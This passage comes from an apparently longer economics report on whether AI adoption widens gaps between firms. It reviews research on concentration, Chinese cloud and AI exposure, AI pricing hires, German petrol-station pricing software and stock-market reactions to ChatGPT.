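When the researchers fitted the model to US data, it produced an adoption rate of 15.2% instead of 18%, so the model's economy is very close to the peak. A small change in the model's assumptions could put it on either side. Several of those assumptions, such as how much AI contributes relative to the skilled staff who run it, have no agreed value. The researchers also measured the price of AI by the price of graphics chips, which they estimate fell 43-fold between 2010 and 2025. The price of a finished claims system has probably fallen much less.

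In the model, adopting AI also means paying to reorganise and employing people with AI skills, whereas the Census counts even an insurer with a few chatbot licences as an adopter. By the model's definition, US adoption might still be well below 15%.

The timing also fits the model poorly. The share of US firms using AI was under 6% in 2018 and, by the Census Bureau's older and narrower question, still only about 10% in late 2025. The economy therefore probably spent most of 2019–2025 below the model's turning point of 15%. In that range the model predicts that more AI will raise concentration, but the regression found almost no link between the two in those years. Listed companies adopt AI earlier than the average firm, so concentration in their industries may have peaked sooner. Even so, the data fit a general pattern of rising and then falling concentration better than they fit a peak at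 15% adoption.

The researchers also use markups to infer why AI spread. In the model, cheaper AI raises the average markup at every stage, while a lower fixed cost first raises it and later reduces it. They conclude that cheaper AI was the main cause, because markups and AI adverts rose together throughout. For the years before 2019, that conclusion rests on the link that disappears when they include all industries.

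Even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about whether gaps between firms last, because the model is static: it compares final outcomes and leaves out the years in between. It therefore omits head starts, productivity dips after adoption and late adopters catching up. A firm's productivity also fixes its rank, so the largest firm can lose market share but always remains the largest.

### Cloud computing and AI in China

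Research on China comes closer to isolating a cause. Before 2013, foreign companies could not freely sell computing over the internet there. That year the government let them in through local partners, and Microsoft, Amazon and IBM announced services. Several Chinese providers started at about the same time, and a price war followed. In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) used the resulting fall in prices to study cloud computing and AI, which both depend on rented computing power.

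They measured each industry's exposure from the business descriptions that Chinese firms must register. An industry was more exposed to cloud computing if more of its firms in 2012 had used words such as "online" or "software", and more exposed to AI if more had used words such as "algorithms", "machine learning" or "automation". They then used difference-in-differences to test whether, among 89 broad industries, those with more exposure changed more after 2013.

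| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| HHI, based on sales | 19% to 28% lower | 10% to 14% higher |
| Number of new firms | 13% to 25% higher | No clear effect |
| Chance of closing, smallest third of firms | 18% higher | 1% higher |
| Chance of closing, middle third | 14% higher | 5% lower |
| Chance of closing, largest third | 12% higher | 22% lower |

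The closure figures follow individual firms, which the researchers grouped by their size in 2007, so these firms were already established when computing became cheap. Large incumbents in industries exposed to AI became much more likely to survive and less likely to become takeover targets. But a firm can stay in business for decades while its rivals outgrow it, so survival doesn't show that these incumbents stayed ahead.

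Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast between AI and cloud computing to fixed costs. Cloud computing lets a small firm rent what it would otherwise have to buy, while AI at that time needed specialists and a lot of data. Among listed Chinese companies, those that began using AI later had more fixed assets relative to their income, while those that began using cloud computing had fewer. The French evidence in *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* is consistent with the explanation for cloud computing, since smaller firms grew more from buying cloud services than larger ones did.

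If fixed costs explain why cloud computing and AI in China after 2013 had different effects, a chatbot sold by monthly subscription may affect an industry more like cloud computing did. A twenty-person insurance broker can use one without hiring a data scientist. But rebuilding a claims process around AI would still favour large insurers.

The Chinese results for AI have several weaknesses. They measure an industry's exposure to AI rather than firms' use of it, so a large firm in an exposed industry may have had no AI. Most of the industries with high exposure to AI but low exposure to the cloud were in manufacturing, so the results may partly describe automated machinery. Anything else that favoured large manufacturers after 2013 would also look like an effect of AI. In addition, the government began promoting AI and the cloud in the same year.

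The researchers also found that AI had no clear effect on the average size of firms or on how widely sizes varied. A shift of sales to the largest firms would normally widen that variation. Perhaps too few of the largest firms gained to affect the measure, but the result makes the rise in concentration less convincing. The concentration figures also stop in 2016, three years after prices fell, so they can't show whether the gap that opened has lasted.

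### Which companies use AI to set prices?

Some firms use AI to choose their prices, which could raise their sales, their markups or both. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of US pricing job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 1.34% in early 2024.

Larger companies were more likely to advertise for AI pricing staff. Among listed companies with similar productivity, age and finances, one with twice the sales in 2010 was about 7 percentage points more likely to have done so by early 2024. Size made no clear difference to the share of a company's pricing adverts that asked for AI skills. As with ChatGPT Enterprise, size was a better predictor of whether a company adopted AI than of how heavily the company used it.

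Adams and colleagues then compared companies' growth from 2010 to 2023. The table shows the extra growth associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the share of pricing job adverts that listed AI skills.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | +0.4% (not significant) | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Middle third | +1.7% | +1.2% |
| Largest third | +3.2% | −0.2% (not significant) |

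The largest companies gained the most sales but did not raise their markups, so they probably grew by selling more rather than by charging more relative to their costs. An insurer might do this by finding careful drivers whom its rivals overcharge and offering them a better price. Mid-sized companies increased both their sales and their markups.

These links, like Babina and colleagues' results for AI staff in general, may arise because a growing company can more easily afford a pricing team. The comparison is also within broad sectors, where many companies are not direct rivals. Adverts miss pricing software bought from vendors, which Adams and colleagues expect small firms to rely on most. Some of the small companies that appear to have no AI pricing may therefore have bought it, so the first row is poor evidence that AI pricing doesn't help them.

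### Rival petrol stations with pricing software

Among German petrol stations, the effect of buying AI pricing software depended on whether rivals had it too. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied these stations, which must report every price change to the government as it happens, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The software became widely available to them in 2017, and Harrington (2024) notes that they widely adopted a product from one outside supplier, a2i Systems.

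No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how each station behaved. According to an article by two of them, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

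A station with a good manager might be more likely to buy the software, and might earn more even without it. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrumental variable, reasoning that head office often helps stations pay for new technology. They estimate that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by about 15% on average. The estimate would be wrong if brands changed their pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

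Stations gained from adopting only if they had rivals nearby, although better demand forecasts should also have helped stations without rivals. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found no change in average margins where only one of two stations adopted.

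The earlier version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. By then, each station was more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains little by undercutting a rival that matches it within minutes, so prices can stay high without an agreement between the owners. The researchers know of no direct evidence that any of these companies broke the law.

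Suppose stations A and B each sell a million litres a year at a margin of 8 cents a litre, so each earns €80,000 before other costs. If only A buys the software, average margins don't change. If B buys it too, the margin rises to 11 cents and each earns €110,000, provided that drivers buy as much petrol as before. Both stations gain €30,000 at their customers' expense, but neither gets ahead of the other. Each still has half the market, and the HHI is still 5,000.

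Competitors could coordinate prices more easily if they used the same software supplier. Clark and Ershov describe how software that draws on data from several competitors could coordinate their prices, as the organiser of a cartel would. The researchers couldn't observe which product each station used, so the German results don't show whether the stations needed to use the same one.

Pricing software might also help explain why markups rose with AI hiring in the US after 2019 while concentration did not. In the German case, markups rose because rivals used similar tools and competed less, which didn't require any of them to take sales from the others. But petrol is nearly identical at every station and its prices are public, so the effect may be much weaker for a product like commercial insurance, where each customer gets a private quote.

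Shared software could still preserve a gap that already existed. If station A had 70% of the local market, station B's simplest way to catch up would be to charge less, but A's software would match every cut. The German data cover prices but not litres sold, so they can't show whether market shares moved less once both stations had adopted the software.

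## What do share prices say about winners and losers?

Because a company's share price reflects the profit that investors expect, it can hint at how long they think a lead from AI will last. Profit that arrives later is worth less today:

value today = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + d) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + d)² + …

where d is the yearly return that investors want. Suppose insurer A is worth $1 billion, investors want 8% a year, and they come to expect that AI will add $10 million to A's yearly profit.

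| How long investors expect the extra profit to last | Value today | Rise in A's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $26 million | 2.6% |
| 10 years | $67 million | 6.7% |
| 20 years | $98 million | 9.8% |
| For ever | $125 million | 12.5% |

A share price alone can't show how long investors expect a gain to last. The same yearly gain is worth almost four times as much if they expect it to last 20 years instead of three. A rise of 9.8% could therefore mean that they expect $38 million a year for three years, or a little over a quarter of that each year for 20 years.

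A lead also stops pushing the share price up once investors expect it. If A's shares jump by 9.8% and A then earns the extra profit that investors predicted, its shareholders get an ordinary 8% a year after that. A lasting lead may therefore appear as a single jump in the share price, but the same jump may appear when investors expect extra profit that never comes.

### The two weeks after ChatGPT's release

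Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, examined how investors reacted to ChatGPT. They started with 19,265 tasks that make up 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise. An OpenAI model did the scoring. Each occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and

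company's exposure = sum of (share of staff in each occupation × that occupation's exposure)

An insurer with 60% of its staff in jobs with an average exposure score of 0.5 and 40% in jobs with an average of 0.2 would have an exposure of 38%. The average across 2,518 US-listed companies was 35%. The staff records date from March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so they don't include any workforce changes companies made in response to it.

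In the two weeks from 30 November 2022, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed fifth, or almost 5% in total. The two groups had shown no obvious difference in trend beforehand, and the gap did not reverse afterwards.

Other news also moved share prices in those weeks. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, which helps some kinds of company more than others. Eisfeldt and her co-authors adjusted for five common influences on share returns, which should remove much of this effect but perhaps not all.

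Industry explained only 31% of the variation in exposure, so most of it was between companies in the same industry. The gap in returns also remained when the researchers ranked companies only against others in their industry. The first version of the study, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), puts that gap at about 0.4 points a day, nearly as large as the gap across all companies, although other figures there imply about 0.65. These industries are fairly broad, and one of them, professional, scientific and technical services, includes both law firms and engineering consultants.

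In the first version of their paper, Eisfeldt and her co-authors found that companies more exposed to AI did better than less exposed ones in finance and manufacturing, but worse in property and leasing. They suggest that new entrants might displace the exposed companies there.

If investors calculated sensibly, a 5% gap in share prices probably meant they expected the gains to last much longer than three years. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and earns $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, a $50 million rise in its value is worth about $5 million of extra profit a year for 20 years, a 10% increase, or $19 million a year for three years, an increase of nearly 40%. Few companies could have saved enough with the ChatGPT of 2022 to raise profit by nearly 40% so soon. Investors may also have simply been excited.

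### Why exposure doesn't identify the early adopter

A company can be highly exposed without using any AI. Two insurers with the same mix of jobs have the same exposure, even if one adopts AI ten years before the other. The jump in share prices after ChatGPT's release therefore shows which companies investors thought had more to gain, not whether investors expected early adopters to stay ahead of late ones.

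The gap in returns could mean that investors expected some rivals to become more alike. Suppose insurer B employs far more clerks than insurer A to process the same number of claims. B is more exposed to AI, which may let it cut costs that A never had. B's shares would then rise more than A's because investors expect B to catch up.

The evidence on profit is consistent with investors expecting lower costs. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that exposed companies cut job adverts most for their most exposed occupations and became more profitable. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, points out that analysts raised their forecasts of these companies' earnings but not their sales. In the 2010s, by contrast, companies that hired more AI staff gained both sales and market value, apparently through new products. If investors after 2022 were betting on savings, they were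 also betting that competition would not soon force companies to pass all of those savings on to customers.

Exposure had a significantly larger effect on share prices at companies with more data, which is one reason to expect companies to keep their savings. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that data tend to be specific to the incumbent that holds them, so new entrants can't compete away all the gains. But insurer B has an archive of claims too, so data may protect both A and B from a start-up without keeping either ahead of the other.

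In a talk recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert reported that more exposed companies later adopted more generative AI, as measured by the share of their job adverts that mentioned generative AI skills by the end of 2024. As in Schubert's study of remote work, companies with more technical and managerial skills adopted more readily, so industry leaders that have those skills might pull further ahead. The share-price results don't test whether they do.

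### Which S&P 500 companies do investors reward?

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* comes closer to measuring adoption, because it scores companies' annual reports from 1 to 5 for their current use of AI. A score of 2 means the company is exploring AI, 3 means it uses AI in particular products or processes, 4 means it uses AI in production and expects a financial result, and only 5 counts as deep adoption.

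| Share of companies with deep adoption | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Technology | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 0% | 3.8% |
| All others | 1.0% | 5.7% |

The rise from 1% to 5.7% excludes technology and finance companies, though the study's conclusion doesn't make this clear. Half of the technology companies were deep adopters by 2025, and many of them sell AI or the equipment to run it.

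The researchers compared each company with itself from 2016 to 2025. Deep adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee, and the estimated difference for non-technology companies was almost zero. Companies had about 4% less revenue per employee when they were exploring AI or using it in a few products than when their reports mentioned no current use. Among non-technology companies, profit margins were 12.6 percentage points higher with deep adoption, but the study counts only 19 non-technology companies with deep adoption, and an effect that large would more than double a typical margin.

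To see whether investors rewarded adoption, the researchers used Tobin's q, which they calculate as a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A company with a market value of $10 billion and assets with a book value of $5 billion has a q of 2. The table compares companies that have adopted AI deeply with companies that don't mention currently using it. The figures for technology are sums of the study's coefficients.

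| Difference in log q with deep adoption | Technology | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the same company at other times | +0.154 | −0.232 |
| The same, without two unusual companies | +0.152 | −0.133 |
| Also compared with others in its sector that year | −0.160 | −0.133 |
| The same, without the two companies | −0.159 | −0.027 |

The two unusual companies are Align Technology, which makes dental products, and Paycom, which makes payroll software. Both lost much of their market value after 2022 because of weak demand or slower growth, just as they began to use more AI. Excluding them removes much of the apparent share-price penalty for AI adoption outside the technology sector.

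In the first row, a technology company's q is about 17% higher when it has adopted AI deeply. In the third row, which removes changes that affected the whole sector that year, q is about 15% lower. The study doesn't report whether the second figure clearly differs from zero, and it describes the link between adoption and q as mostly becoming insignificant. The premium in the first row therefore seems to reflect a rise in the whole sector's value while its companies were adopting AI, not an advantage for those that adopted more.

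Cause and effect may also run the other way. The researchers think highly valued companies are more likely to adopt AI, which fits the much higher market values of companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise.

The scores are a crude way to compare direct rivals. Caterpillar, which builds AI into its machines, scored 1 in all ten years, and so did Netflix, whose recommendations have long relied on machine learning. In 2025, 61% of insurers and 85% of banks scored 3, and no insurer scored 5. Two insurers with the same score could have very different claims systems, and the study would not detect it if investors who know the companies well valued them differently as a result.

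### Software shares in 2026

Shares in companies that sell software by subscription fell early in 2026. Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, who chaired Schubert's session at the Atlanta Fed, said that shares in many of the data-rich companies once expected to benefit from AI had fallen in February and March. Anthropic and OpenAI had released tools that competed with those companies' products.

A company's share price can fall sharply without any change in its current profit. If investors had expected a software company to earn $10 million a year for 20 years and now expect it to do so for only ten, the present value of those profits drops from $98 million to $67 million, or by about a third. Share prices can likewise rise when investors expect profits to last longer, and investors stand to lose the most when they wrongly believe a company's lead is permanent.

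Fears that AI would disrupt software companies had eased by autumn. In an August commentary, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, Henriques (2026) called the sell-off "a misguided panic" that had also hurt resilient companies, and presented Salesforce and IBM as thriving with AI. On 6 October, Sunil (2026) reported in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* that the sector's shares had reached new highs for the year as earnings expectations rose.

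These swings mostly reflect expectations about whether AI suppliers will take business from software suppliers, so they reveal little about whether one software company will stay ahead of another. Lango (2026), in *SaaSmageddon Survivors*, picks five software shares that supposedly gained from the panic, but anyone who chooses after prices have moved can find some winners. If the whole sector falls and then recovers, a gap between two of its companies is meaningful only if it remains afterwards.

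Apple's shares show how such a gap can depend on investors' mood. Apple took a cautious approach to AI, scoring 1 for adoption every year, unlike Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. According to the S&P 500 study, its shares fell in June 2025, when investors were enthusiastic about AI and found Apple's new features disappointing. Around the start of 2026, when investors feared an AI bubble, Apple's shares held up better than those of several of the large companies most closely tied to AI.

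Some companies that do little with AI have also tried to benefit from the enthusiasm for it. The shoe company Allbirds announced that it would rename itself "NewBird AI", and its shares rose by more than 600%. The announcement can't have improved its shoe business by that much. Chava noted that executives in every industry now mention AI to investors, because analysts are unhappy with a company that has no AI strategy. Annual reports are somewhat more reliable, since US law prohibits materially misleading statements in them, but a company can still describe a modest project in flattering terms.

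### Are investors pricing gaps between rivals?

Investors seem to be pricing in differences between sectors, and between companies with different kinds of work, more than lasting gaps between early and late adopters. Share prices within industries did diverge in reaction to ChatGPT, and the size of the reaction suggests that investors expected some of the gains to last, but the divergence was related to companies' mix of jobs. The only study in this report that relates share values to reported adoption finds no clear premium for adopters over other companies in the same sector.

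Winners and losers also don't divide neatly into AI suppliers and everyone else. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia more than doubled in early 2023, but shares in many software companies, also in the technology sector, fell three years later. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured how closely companies' weekly share returns moved with unexpected changes in AI consumption. Retail had the strongest positive link. The average for high technology was close to zero, which could hide gains at some companies and losses at others. Among S&P 500 companies, the vaccine maker Moderna had the most negative link, although it scored 5 for AI adoption in 2025. Many other factors could also have moved its share price since the pandemic.

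A more direct test would measure how a firm's shares move on the day a slower rival catches up. Suppose firm A's shares rose by 9.8% because investors expected its AI to bring in extra profit for 20 years. If firm B then launches a comparable system and investors cut their estimate to three years, A's shares should fall by nearly 7%. If they hardly move, investors either already expected B's launch or think A's advantage lies in something B still doesn't have.
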